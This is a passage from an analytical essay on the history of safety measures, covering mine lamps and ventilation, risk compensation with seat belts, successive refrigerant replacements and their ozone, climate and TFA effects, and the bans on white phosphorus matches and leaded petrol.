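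Murray and Silvestre credit these declines to a series of small improvements, several of which corrected faults in the first lamps. The Belgian engineer Mathieu-Louis Mueseler built a heavier lamp that gave more light and stayed lit in a slight breeze. In France, Jean-Baptiste Marsaut designed one that worked in both still and moving air. Chemists mixed dynamite with salts so that it exploded at a lower temperature and was less likely to ignite firedamp. No single great invention explains the declines, since steam power had come to the mines earlier, and electricity and coal-cutting machines became common only later.

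Ventilation changed even more. The usual method in 1850 was to burn a furnace at the bottom of a shaft, so that hot air rose and drew stale air out of the mine. Large steam-driven fans gradually replaced these furnaces. Théophile Guibal, a Frenchman teaching in Belgium, designed the most successful fan, and one British colliery had a Guibal fan 50 feet across. In the Ruhr, Germany's main coalfield, the number of fans grew from 20 in 1871 to 316 in 1900. By 1892 all French mines but one had mechanical ventilation. During the 1890s, deaths from explosions fell to nearly zero in all five countries.

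To test whether fans had made mines safer, Murray and Silvestre compared the number of fans with death rates in France from 1880 to 1899 and in Prussia from 1867 to 1900. If better air was preventing deaths, deaths from explosions should have fallen as mines installed fans, while deaths from collapsing roofs should have stayed about the same. This is roughly what they found. They also looked at how many fans had been running the year before, because owners might buy a fan after a fatal explosion, which would make the fan seem to have caused the deaths.

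The test covers only two countries and 54 yearly observations, and it treats the Ruhr's fans as representative of all Prussia. There were no comparable figures for lamps or explosives, so the case for those depends on engineers' reports and the timing of the decline.

### Did the mining laws help?

Murray and Silvestre found "no conclusive link" in general between regulation and fewer mining deaths. Mainly because of the timing, they doubt some historians' claim that government inspectors made mines safer. Effective inspection in Britain began in 1872, by which time the overall death rate had already fallen by more than half, and the rate rose in the first few years afterwards. France tightened its rules after a commission reported in 1881, yet its death rate from explosions peaked around 1890.

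Murray and Silvestre found stronger evidence of a benefit from the German law of 1892, which required closer inspection. Fewer miners died in collapses of walls and roofs after it took effect. This is plausible because an inspector can see a missing prop more easily than a pocket of gas. The results were mixed for France, where a law of 1884 made it easier for miners to form unions. Murray and Silvestre suggest that unions may have formed first in the most dangerous mines.

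They probably draw too sharp a line between technology and regulation. Belgium made the Mueseler lamp compulsory in 1851, and one historian they cite attributes much of the fall in Belgian deaths to its widespread use. Miners carried this better lamp partly because the law required them to. Governments also paid for the laboratories that tested lamps and explosives.

### Coal dust and the Courrières disaster

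Lamps and fans were meant to prevent gas explosions, but fine coal dust hanging in the air can also explode. Michael Faraday and the geologist Charles Lyell investigated the Haswell explosion of 1844 for the British government. Their work indicated that dust might explode even without firedamp, but French researchers did not learn of it. In 1875 an explosion in a French mine thought to be free of gas made investigators suspect dust. A few years later, two eminent French scientists, Ernest Mallard and Henry Le Chatelier, mistakenly claimed that coal dust could not explode without firedamp.

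Because of their reputations, French research went in the wrong direction for decades. In the mid-1880s a Prussian commission found in rigorous tests that some kinds of coal dust were explosive and others were not. On 10 March 1906 an explosion at Courrières, in northern France, killed 1,099 miners, more than six times the number killed in all French coal-mine accidents in 1885.

France's death rate had fallen steadily before this. By 1901, the last year in the table for France, it was about a quarter of its 1853 level. In 1906 it rose to about 70 per 10,000 workers, much higher than in 1853. A low death rate over several decades is good evidence about frequent accidents but weak evidence about a rare disaster with a different cause. The French had reduced the hazard they understood, and the authority of two scientists had discouraged them from looking for the other.

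### Do safer cars make drivers careless?

The Davy lamp is an early example of risk compensation, in which people take more risk because a safety measure protects them. Most of the extra risk seems to have come from owners who opened dangerous seams rather than from miners who became careless. The effect is easier to measure with cars, because many more people use them and the records are far better.

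Risk compensation cancels the whole benefit of a safety device only if people's behaviour changes a great deal. If a device cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by a share *d*, and drivers respond by crashing more often by a share *c*, drivers' deaths are multiplied by (1 − *d*)(1 + *c*). The benefit disappears when *c* = *d*/(1 − *d*). A seat belt that halved the chance of death would therefore lose its whole benefit to drivers only if those who wore it crashed twice as often. The belt does not protect pedestrians, however, so any extra crashes would harm them with no offsetting benefit.

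In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the offset had been almost complete. Engineering studies implied that American road deaths would have been about 20 per cent higher without the safety devices that federal rules had required since the 1960s. Peltzman used earlier trends to estimate how many people would have died without the rules, and found that about as many had died with them. His figures over time suggested that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians had died than expected, which is consistent with risk compensation. His comparison between states did not show the same pattern.

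This method depends heavily on an accurate prediction. If Peltzman's estimate of deaths without the rules was about a fifth too low, his results would show none of the rules' benefit.

Most later research has not supported a full offset. The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav published one of the better tests in 2003, which relied on American states introducing seat belt laws at different times. They found that wearing belts reduced total road deaths, and found no significant evidence that it made people drive less carefully. They also concluded that belts saved fewer lives than the federal road safety agency had estimated.

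Profit is one likely reason why mine owners would have used up so much of the lamp's benefit when drivers apparently use up little of the benefit of seat belts. The lamp gave owners access to valuable coal, while a seat belt gives a driver little reason to go faster. The owners also took most of the profit from a dangerous seam, even though most of the risk fell on the miners.

### How much of car safety comes from seat belts

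The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* that its vehicle standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, about 40,000 of them in 2019. These figures stop before self-driving cars carried many passengers. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) puts the cost of the standards over the same period at just over $1 trillion and the benefits, including quality of life, at $17.3 trillion. It attributes 63 per cent of the net benefit to the legal requirements and the rest to manufacturers' voluntary improvements.

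An earlier NHTSA study estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. The yearly number rose from 115 in 1960, when few people wore even a lap belt, to 27,621 in 2012, according to the Federal Register (2015). NHTSA's *Seat Belts Save Lives* attributes 329,715 of the total, about 54 per cent, to seat belts. Air bags, energy-absorbing steering columns and other vehicle technologies account for the rest.

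NHTSA modeled these totals from deaths in real crashes, using estimates of how well each device works to calculate how many more people would have died without it. If belts made drivers less careful, NHTSA could be counting people as saved in crashes that would not otherwise have happened. The totals therefore cannot settle the argument with Peltzman, and Cohen and Einav's lower estimate is a reason to think they are somewhat high.

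Even so, seat belts are probably the most important safety device in a car by a wide margin. Crawford's list of road safety measures doesn't show this, because it puts belts, crumple zones and air bags side by side. But belts are not a single fix either, since NHTSA estimates that other devices saved nearly 284,000 lives. That estimate doesn't include any lives saved by divided highways, driver licensing or campaigns against drunk driving.

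A belt also works only if people wear it. According to NHTSA, more than 92 per cent of people wear belts in American states where police can stop a driver just for not wearing one. In the other states 83 per cent do, so the share who travel unbelted is about twice as large.

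## Refrigerant gases: four generations of safer replacements

A refrigerator moves heat with a fluid that boils at a low temperature. The liquid evaporates in pipes inside the cabinet and absorbs heat from the food. A compressor then squeezes the vapour, which condenses in pipes outside the cabinet and releases the heat into the room. The same fluid can circulate for decades without harming anyone as long as it stays in the pipes. But pipes crack, and scrap dealers cut them open, so safety depends heavily on what the fluid does once it escapes.

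Since 1930 manufacturers have changed their main refrigerants three times, each time to get rid of a hazard.

| Refrigerants | Hazard they reduced | Hazard they brought or left | Time until people recognized it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia, sulphur dioxide, methyl chloride (from the 1870s) | Explosions of ether, an earlier refrigerant | Poisoning, sometimes fire | Almost none |
| Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs (announced 1930) | Poisoning and fire | Ozone loss, global warming | 44 years for ozone |
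| HCFCs and HFCs (mostly from about 1990) | Ozone loss | Global warming, though less than from CFCs | Known early on |
| Hydrofluoroolefins, or HFOs (from about 2010) | Global warming | A persistent acid in rain and water | Known early on, but its harm is in dispute |

### Leaks in the kitchen

Nearly all early refrigerants were flammable, toxic or both, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Refrigerant Safety*. Ammonia burns the eyes and lungs, and sulphur dioxide chokes, but both smell so strongly that people usually flee from a leak. Methyl chloride leaks are harder to notice because the gas has only a faint smell. It killed several people in Chicago in 1928 and 1929 when it leaked from household refrigerators.

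On 15 May 1929, toxic fumes from burning X-ray film killed more than 120 people at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. Many accounts wrongly blame a leaking refrigerant. The clinic kept thousands of films in its basement, where a hot steam pipe or a light bulb probably ignited them. Film then consisted largely of cellulose nitrate, which gives off carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides when it burns with little air. Survivors described yellow-brown fumes, which fits nitrogen dioxide, whereas the refrigerant methyl chloride is colourless. The disaster did not start the search for a safer refrigerant either, since the EPA dates that search to 1926.

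### A gas that people could breathe

Thomas Midgley, the American engineer who had earlier put lead in petrol, took on that search. He and two colleagues noticed that the refrigerants of the time contained only a few elements, clustered around fluorine in the periodic table. Fluorine itself is toxic, but they thought some of its compounds might be harmless. A wrong boiling point in the published literature also made one of these compounds look promising. Within three days they had made CFC-12, a molecule of one carbon, two chlorine and two fluorine atoms.

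They tested it on a guinea pig, which showed no ill effects. When they repeated the test with another sample, the animal died. Four of their five bottles of one ingredient contained water, which had produced the poison gas phosgene during the reaction. The EPA suggests that the discovery might have come years later if they had opened one of those four first.

In April 1930 Midgley announced the new refrigerants to the American Chemical Society by inhaling CFC-12 and blowing out a candle with it. The demonstration showed that the gas was neither poisonous nor flammable, the two dangers people worried about in a refrigerant. Nobody asked where the gas went afterwards, and for decades no instrument was sensitive enough to detect it in the open air.

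Because CFCs seemed harmless, people used them for far more than refrigeration. During the Second World War they propelled insecticide sprays that protected troops from malaria. Hairsprays, deodorants, plastic foams and cleaning solvents followed, and by 1963 yearly sales of the five main products had reached 372 million pounds. Manufacturers would not have put a toxic refrigerant such as sulphur dioxide in hairspray. A spray can releases all its gas within months, while a refrigerator may hold it for decades. As with the miner's lamp, people used the added safety to do something new, which made the eventual harm much greater.

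CFCs also posed some risk indoors. About 65 people, mostly teenagers, died after deliberately inhaling them from spray cans, a practice that can disturb the heart's rhythm.

### How a stable gas destroys ozone

Most gases that people release do not last long in the lower atmosphere. Rain washes some of them out, and hydroxyl radicals, which are very reactive fragments of water molecules, attack many of the others by pulling off a hydrogen atom. CFCs hardly dissolve in water and have no hydrogen to pull off. The stability that kept them from burning or poisoning anyone therefore also keeps them in the air. A molecule of CFC-12 lasts about a century, which is long enough for air currents to carry it up into the stratosphere. The ultraviolet light there is strong enough to break it apart and free a chlorine atom:

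CF₂Cl₂ + ultraviolet light → CF₂Cl + Cl

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The last two reactions turn an ozone molecule (O₃) and an oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules and leave the chlorine atom unchanged. The chlorine atom can repeat the cycle thousands of times before another reaction removes it from the cycle, so a small amount of CFC destroys a large amount of ozone. Ozone absorbs most of the sun's UVB radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts.

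The loss is worst over Antarctica in spring. NOAA (2026), a news release from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, explains that a ring of winter wind traps very cold air there, and thin clouds form in it. Reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine into a form that destroys ozone once sunlight returns, through a variant of the cycle above.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone in this way. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985.

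### The parts of the Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to control ozone-depleting substances. Every country has since ratified it. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, reports that its members have phased out 99.5 per cent of these substances.

The core of the Montreal Protocol is a set of deadlines. The 1987 text required richer countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required them to phase out CFCs completely by 1996, with small exemptions, and gave developing countries until 2010.

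The deadlines would have been hard to meet without substitutes. HCFCs contain hydrogen as well as chlorine, so hydroxyl radicals destroy most of them before they reach the stratosphere. HFCs contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone. Within months of the treaty, the world's major producers agreed to share the testing of the candidates. The tests ranged from short exposures to studies of cancer and reproduction in rats, and were much more extensive than Midgley's test on a guinea pig. Nine replacements reached the market in less than ten years. HCFCs were a stopgap, and the treaty now requires countries to phase them out too, by 2020 in the richer ones and by 2030 in the rest, apart from small amounts for servicing old equipment.

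The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. A shared fund helps poorer countries pay for the change. In November 2026 members agreed on US$695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money and the rest is carried over.

Finally, scientists measure the gases in the air, which shows whether governments are reporting truthfully. In 2018 they found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising although reported production was close to zero. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon after. These checks are now at risk. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. At the November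 meeting, members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on a decision.

The treaty supports the accumulation claim less clearly than city fires do. One family of chemicals caused most of the damage, a few companies made it, and one treaty got rid of nearly all of it. But if one decision and its ordinary enforcement count as one measure, the 1987 decision was not enough, because it would have left half of the richer countries' CFC use in place. Ending the rest took several more decisions, which governments might not have made without substitutes.

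The treaty also does not limit ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstocks to make other chemicals, including some HFCs and HFOs. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that this exemption was based on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent of the amount produced would escape and that production would decline. They found much higher emissions, which could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by seven years, according to Refindustry's *Industrial ODS feedstock emissions may delay ozone recovery* (2026). Treaty members postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

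### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The most recent full scientific assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies continue. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives these dates and reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

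The size of the Antarctic ozone hole in a single year can suggest that the ozone layer is recovering faster or slower than it is. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades. At its peak, it was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that holds in the cold air. If ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels, the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger. NOAA still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

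According to NOAA, the 2022 assessment also raised concerns about nitrous oxide, wildfires, more frequent rocket launches, and proposals to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere, any of which could slow the ozone layer's recovery.

### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

HFCs solved the ozone problem but are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, long the standard refrigerant in cars, warms the climate about as much as 1,500 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The CFC-12 it replaced is several times worse, so the change helped the climate as well as the ozone layer. But demand for cooling was growing fast, and by 2016 HFC consumption was increasing by 10 to 15 per cent a year.

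In October of that year, members of the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to limit HFCs too. The Kigali Amendment requires most richer countries to cut production and consumption by 85 per cent by 2036, and developing countries by 80 or 85 per cent by the mid-2040s. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the treaty's 198 members have ratified it, and that world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), the 2022 assessment estimated that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. This estimate depends on how fast HFC use would otherwise have grown.

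Producers knew early on that HFCs were greenhouse gases, yet 29 years passed between the Montreal Protocol and the Kigali Amendment. Better testing had revealed the hazard with almost no delay, but governments still took decades to act on it.

The atmosphere also contains more HFC-23, one of the most potent of these gases, than countries' reported emissions can explain. In November 2026 treaty members asked their scientific panel for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements.

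### HFOs and trifluoroacetic acid

An HFO is similar to an HFC but has a double bond between two carbon atoms, which hydroxyl radicals attack easily. HFO-1234yf has replaced HFC-134a in many new cars. It lasts about 12 days in the air, compared with about 14 years for HFC-134a, so it has little time to warm the climate. But it is mildly flammable, and it breaks down partly into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA).

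TFA is one of the PFAS, a large group of very persistent fluorine compounds known as "forever chemicals". Both car refrigerants contain a carbon atom with three fluorine atoms attached, and these atoms can stay together when the rest of the molecule breaks up. The fragment reacts with water to form TFA, which falls in rain and collects in lakes, groundwater and plants.

In February 2026, Hart and colleagues published an estimate of how much TFA had come from the older replacements. They used an atmospheric model to follow three HCFCs, six HFCs and four anaesthetics as they spread and broke down. The fluorocarbon industry's summary, *Environmental Deposition of Trifluoroacetic Acid Due To Long‐Lived CFC Replacements and Anaesthetics* (2026), gives their main results. Yearly deposition roughly tripled, from 6,800 tonnes in 2000 (range 5,900 to 7,600) to 21,800 tonnes in 2022 (18,600 to 25,000).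 In total, about 335,500 tonnes reached the ground and the oceans. HFC-134a was the largest source by 2022, although only about 9 per cent of its molecules turned into TFA. The gases in the model accounted for nearly all the observed trend in the Arctic. Farther south, the results pointed to a newer source, HFOs, which the model did not include.

The University of Bristol's *Replacement ‘climate-friendly’ car refrigerant linked to rising forever chemical pollution in Europe* describes how Holland and colleagues compared the two car refrigerants, using a similar model with updated emissions estimates and measurements from a global network of stations. Global emissions of HFC-134a are still about 22 times those of HFO-1234yf, but the newer gas may already produce up to three-quarters as much TFA worldwide. In parts of Europe, it may deposit up to 3.6 times as much TFA as HFC-134a does, even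 on assumptions that favour HFO-1234yf. In the model, the extra deposition occurs over Italy and parts of Austria, Germany, Switzerland and France.

A rough calculation shows why such a small quantity of gas matters. Nearly every molecule of HFO-1234yf becomes TFA, while published estimates for HFC-134a range from 7 to 20 per cent. At 7 per cent, the newer gas produces about 14 times as much TFA per molecule. Its emissions are 22 times lower, so its total is nearly two-thirds of the older gas's. That fraction falls to about half at Hart's figure of 9 per cent, and to less than a quarter at 20 per cent. The calculation ignores differences in molecular weight and the fact that much of the HFC-134a emitted in recent years has yet to break down, but it shows how strongly the global result depends on the uncertain yield from HFC-134a. The European result is less sensitive to that yield, because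 HFO-1234yf breaks down close to where it escapes. Emissions of HFO-1234yf are also highly uncertain, since no international agreement controls or monitors them.

HFOs also differ greatly in how much TFA they produce. Khan, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Global modeling of trifluoroacetic acid surface concentration and deposition*, simulated 15 HFOs, assuming emissions of 10,000 tonnes a year for each. HFO-1234yf produced 9,900 tonnes of TFA, while HFO-1234ze produced between 200 and 3,300 tonnes, depending on the assumed yield. Manufacturers could therefore reduce TFA considerably without giving up HFOs, although a refrigerant that suits one machine may not suit another.

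### How dangerous is TFA?

In June 2026, the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction (category 1B), meaning that it may impair fertility and harm unborn children. The committee also recommended classifying it as very persistent and very mobile. The agency has sent both recommendations to the European Commission, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *ECHA Recommends New Hazard Classifications for TFA & its Inorganic Salts*.

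In 2026, the European Chemicals Agency's risk and socio-economic committees issued separate opinions supporting an EU-wide restriction on PFAS that would cover fluorinated gases. *European Chemical Agency supports EU-wide restriction on ‘forever chemicals’*, by EIA, a group that campaigns against these gases, summarizes both opinions. The risk committee estimated emissions of about 40,000 tonnes of fluorinated gases a year, plus nearly 20,000 tonnes from vehicles and other transport. It concluded that no level of PFAS emissions is safe, because the compounds persist and their concentrations keep rising. The socio-economic committee's draft opinion accepted that some uses would need more time, but found that fluorine-free alternatives exist for many others.

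The industry replies that most TFA is natural. Measurements suggest the Atlantic Ocean alone contains at least 40 million tonnes, and Hart's total for 2000 to 2022 is less than 1 per cent of that. The industry also cites a United Nations scientific panel, which called the risk to people and aquatic life at current concentrations "de minimis", or negligible.

The ocean comparison is weaker than it looks because TFA in European rain reaches drinking water, while TFA in the deep Atlantic does not. The UN panel's finding deserves more weight, and it is consistent with the proposed classification. The European committee classified a hazard, meaning harm that TFA can do at a high enough dose, while the panel judged the risk at the doses people and animals now receive. The disagreement is about the future, because almost nothing breaks TFA down and its concentration will rise as long as emissions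 continue. According to Khan and colleagues, one team that considered emissions of HFO-1234yf up to 2100 thought harm unlikely, while another argued that TFA meets the conditions for a threat to the whole planet. There are still few data on TFA's toxicity, so neither side can be very confident.

### Going back to ammonia, CO₂ and hydrocarbons

Some engineers and campaigners would rather use refrigerants without fluorine. Ammonia, carbon dioxide and hydrocarbons such as propane and isobutane produce no TFA, do not deplete ozone and add very little to warming in the amounts that leak. They are also cheap, and what happens to them in the atmosphere is well understood.

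The dangers of these refrigerants are local and well known. Ammonia is toxic, propane and isobutane are flammable, and carbon dioxide needs high pressure and can suffocate people in a closed room. Large cold stores, which have trained staff and leak detectors, never stopped using ammonia. Many household refrigerators now run on isobutane, in amounts so small that a leak seldom creates an explosive mixture. Large air conditioners in occupied buildings are harder to make safe because they need much more refrigerant.

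These gases can be used again without the accident rate of the 1920s, because sealed compressors, better joints and smaller charges have removed much of the danger that once seemed to make CFCs necessary. In the hierarchy of controls, this means using engineering to contain a familiar hazard instead of making another substitution that might introduce an unfamiliar one.

### Did each change reduce total harm?

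The change to CFCs is the hardest to judge. Nobody has a reliable count of deaths from early refrigerants, but the known accidents look much smaller if Cleveland is excluded. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, is preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer, according to *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) by IGSD, an advocacy institute. That figure is relative to a world in which CFC use continued unchecked, and the harm CFCs actually caused is far smaller, though not negligible.

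Using CFCs in sealed refrigerators was probably worthwhile. It removed a danger from kitchens and helped refrigeration spread, which kept food from spoiling, and the gas escaped slowly. Spray cans brought a much smaller benefit and released all their gas. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and manufacturers found other propellants without much trouble. Midgley's choice was reasonable given what chemists knew in 1930, but continuing to release the gas for convenience after 1974 was a worse decision.

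Replacing CFCs with HCFCs and HFCs greatly reduced the damage to the ozone layer, and the main replacements also warm the climate less per kilogram. The switch was worth making even though the replacements later had to be phased down too, because waiting for a perfect refrigerant would have meant using CFCs for years longer.

Replacing HFCs with HFOs has probably reduced total harm so far, because the climate benefit is large and well understood, while the UN panel considers the present risk from TFA negligible. That assessment could change if TFA proves more toxic than it now seems, and people would have no practical way to remove it from the environment. But in equipment that can safely run on ammonia, carbon dioxide or hydrocarbons, HFOs add a persistent pollutant for little or no climate benefit over those refrigerants.

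## White phosphorus and leaded petrol: when one ban was enough

The strongest historical evidence that one measure can sometimes be enough comes from the bans on white phosphorus in matches and lead in petrol.

### Forty-five years of hygiene rules

Manufacturers first put phosphorus in matches in Vienna in 1833, according to Stockman's *On the Cause of So-Called Phosphorous Necrosis of the Jaw in Match-Workers*. Workers breathed the fumes as they dipped wooden splints into a warm phosphorus paste, dried them and packed them. After some years a worker might have a toothache and lose the tooth. The socket then failed to heal, and the jawbone died and came away in pieces. People called the disease phossy jaw. Its exact mechanism is still unknown, as Devlin explains in *A historical review of 'phossy jaw'* (2023).

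Chemists soon had a safer form of the element, red phosphorus, which is made by heating white phosphorus in a closed vessel and is not poisonous when pure. *Phosphor-Necrosis*, a medical notice from 1865, already stated that there was no reason the law should not prohibit the white kind. But red phosphorus was used in safety matches, which light only on their box. Many customers preferred matches that would strike anywhere, which also kept better in damp climates, according to *Modern Sociology* (1901).

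Most governments therefore tried to make the work safer instead. Sweden's law of 1870 required separate rooms for dipping, drying and packing, special ventilation, washing facilities, a medical examination every three months, and regular breaks from the most dangerous jobs. *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* (Ward, 1926), a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives the best account of the results. From 1901 to 1905, 27 of Sweden's roughly 1,100 phosphorus-match workers developed the disease. From 1911 to 1915, 6 of about 600 did. The rules had helped, but more than 40 years after the law passed, about one worker in a hundred still fell ill over a five-year period.

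Denmark banned white phosphorus matches in 1874. Two hospitals there had treated 11 cases of phossy jaw in five years, and a British government report of 1899 found that nobody knew of any cases since the ban. The Danish industry was small, with 256 workers in 1874, but at the old rate those hospitals would have seen about 55 more patients by 1899.

Britain relied on rules until 1908, and its factories did not always obey them. From 1891 manufacturers had to report cases, but Bryant and May, a large London firm, concealed 17. A court ordered the firm to pay about £25 in fines and costs, which Devlin calls totally inadequate. The main argument against a ban was that foreign competitors would take over the export trade.

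### A treaty and a tax

Two changes made a general ban practical. One was a new match that used phosphorus sesquisulphide, a compound of phosphorus and sulphur. Like the old match, it struck anywhere, but it did not give the workers who made it the disease.

In 1906 seven European countries signed the Bern Convention, a treaty that prohibited the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. Manufacturers who stopped using white phosphorus no longer had to worry about competitors in other member countries who still used it. Britain passed its own ban in 1908 and later joined the convention, as did Japan, India and China.

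The United States did not sign. Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017) recounts that doctors had told Alice Hamilton, an American physician who studied industrial disease, that the country's match factories were too clean to cause phossy jaw. Investigators then visited 15 of the 16 factories in 1908 and 1909 and found more than 150 cases, four of them fatal.

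In 1912 Congress imposed a tax of two cents on every hundred white phosphorus matches, starting in July 1913, and banned their import and export. The Bureau of Labor's *List of Industrial Poisons* (1912) predicted that this would end their manufacture, and it did. The Diamond Match Company, which held the American patent on the sesquisulphide match, had let its competitors use it, so the tax did not give Diamond a monopoly.

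The effect of the ban is easier to establish than that of a miner's lamp or a seat belt, because nobody can get phosphorus necrosis without phosphorus. In Britain, though, the ban accounts for only part of the decline, since reported cases had already fallen from about six a year in the mid-1890s to an average of one a year in 1906–08. Bryant and May announced in 1901 that it would stop using white phosphorus, which probably explains some of that earlier fall.

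### The disease returns in fireworks

White phosphorus remained legal in other products. In 1925 Ward studied the three American factories that put it in fireworks, where 71 people worked with it. She found 14 definite cases of phossy jaw among their employees, two of them fatal. The fireworks also looked like sweets, and at least a dozen small children had died after eating them.

One manufacturer told the bureau that he wanted a federal ban. He thought the work was too dangerous but would not stop while his competitors continued. The Bern Convention had solved the same problem for matches.

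Factories also still had to make the phosphorus. At the one British plant that produced it, 11 workers developed the disease between 1915 and 1918. A man who dried phosphorus sesquisulphide there, the ingredient of the safe match, later developed it too. The ban had moved a little of the danger from many match factories to one chemical plant. An American phosphorus plant that gave its workers free dental care and frequent inspections had only one probable case in about 20 years, so hygiene could work well where few people needed protection.

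If we count a decision and its ordinary enforcement as one measure, the match ban was a single fix for the disease in match factories. This refutes the claim that no hazard has a single fix. The ban did not fix the hazards of white phosphorus in general, because lawmakers had banned only its use in matches.

### Lead goes into petrol

Knock occurs when part of the fuel in an engine explodes before the flame reaches it, which wastes power and can damage the engine. In December 1921, Thomas Midgley's group at General Motors found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead, a penny's worth, to a gallon of petrol prevented knock. The new fuel went on sale in February 1923, although doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous.

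The first victims of leaded petrol were the workers who made the additive. In late October 1924, five of the 49 people in a unit at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died within days, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985, *A 'Gift of God'?*). Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, counts seven deaths there and at least twelve at two other plants. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol.

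On 20 May 1925 the US Surgeon General brought industry, labour and public health experts together in Washington. A representative of Ethyl, the company that sold the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God" because it would save oil. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. He thought that companies should have to prove such a substance harmless before selling it. Hamilton doubted that any precautions could work outside a factory, and asked how anyone was going to "control the whole country".

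Ethyl suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed seven scientists, who had about seven months to investigate. They examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers who had used leaded petrol for up to two years and others who had not. Their report, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesney and colleagues, 1926), found "no good grounds" for a ban as long as proper regulations controlled the fuel.

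The committee acknowledged that a study of this kind could find obvious poisoning but not slow harm to millions of people. It warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease, and it urged Congress to pay for further research. Sales resumed, but Congress never funded the research. Ethyl and scientists it paid did most of the later studies.

Industry leaders told the public that there was no alternative to lead. Kovarik argues that this was false, since General Motors had found other additives, and its research chief admitted at the conference that alcohols and some other fuels could also prevent knock. The research chief doubted that the industry could supply enough of them. These alternatives would probably have cost more than lead, but nobody seriously tested whether drivers would have paid the higher price.

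### Catalytic converters and the fall in blood lead

The American phase-down began partly because of efforts to reduce smog. In 1970 Congress ordered deep cuts in the exhaust gases that cause it, and carmakers met the new limits with catalytic converters. In a converter, a thin layer of platinum or similar metals helps turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Lead coats the metal and ruins it. Most new American cars therefore needed unleaded petrol from the 1975 model year, and the EPA required larger filling stations to sell it. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer profited from the additive.

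Converters alone would have removed lead only as fast as people replaced their cars. The EPA also proposed health-based limits on lead in February 1972. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the agency held that the law did not require irrefutable evidence of harm. The official in charge struggled to find scientists who would publicly support the rule. A court upheld the final version in 1976. By 1986 the EPA allowed only a tenth of a gram of lead per gallon, down from more than two grams in the early 1970s, and a complete ban for road vehicles followed in 1996.

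Average blood lead in Americans then fell by 78 per cent, from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–80 to 2.8 in 1988–91, according to the US national health survey, which tests the blood of a sample of the population. Between 1976 and 1980, it fell by more than a third, roughly in step with the amount of lead refiners used.

Other sources of lead also shrank. The United States banned lead from household paint in 1978, and food companies stopped sealing cans with lead solder during the 1980s. The change in cans probably explains part of the later decline. But most of that change came after 1980, so it cannot explain much of the early drop, for which petrol is the best explanation. Lead in American air has fallen by 99 per cent since 1980, according to the EPA.

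Other countries took much longer, and 117 still used leaded petrol in 2002. *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a press release from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), describes a campaign that paid for refinery upgrades and met resistance from oil dealers and lead producers. Algeria was the last country to stop selling the fuel for cars, in July 2021. UNEP estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. The exact number is uncertain because it depends on how much lead people would otherwise have absorbed.

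Leaded petrol is therefore a less tidy case than matches. Each government needed several decisions, and refiners needed time and money to carry them out. But every step helped remove the same additive from the same product, and people did not have to drive differently or wear protective equipment. Removing lead was much closer to a single fix than to the long list of measures that made cars safer in crashes.

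### What replaced the lead, and what stayed behind

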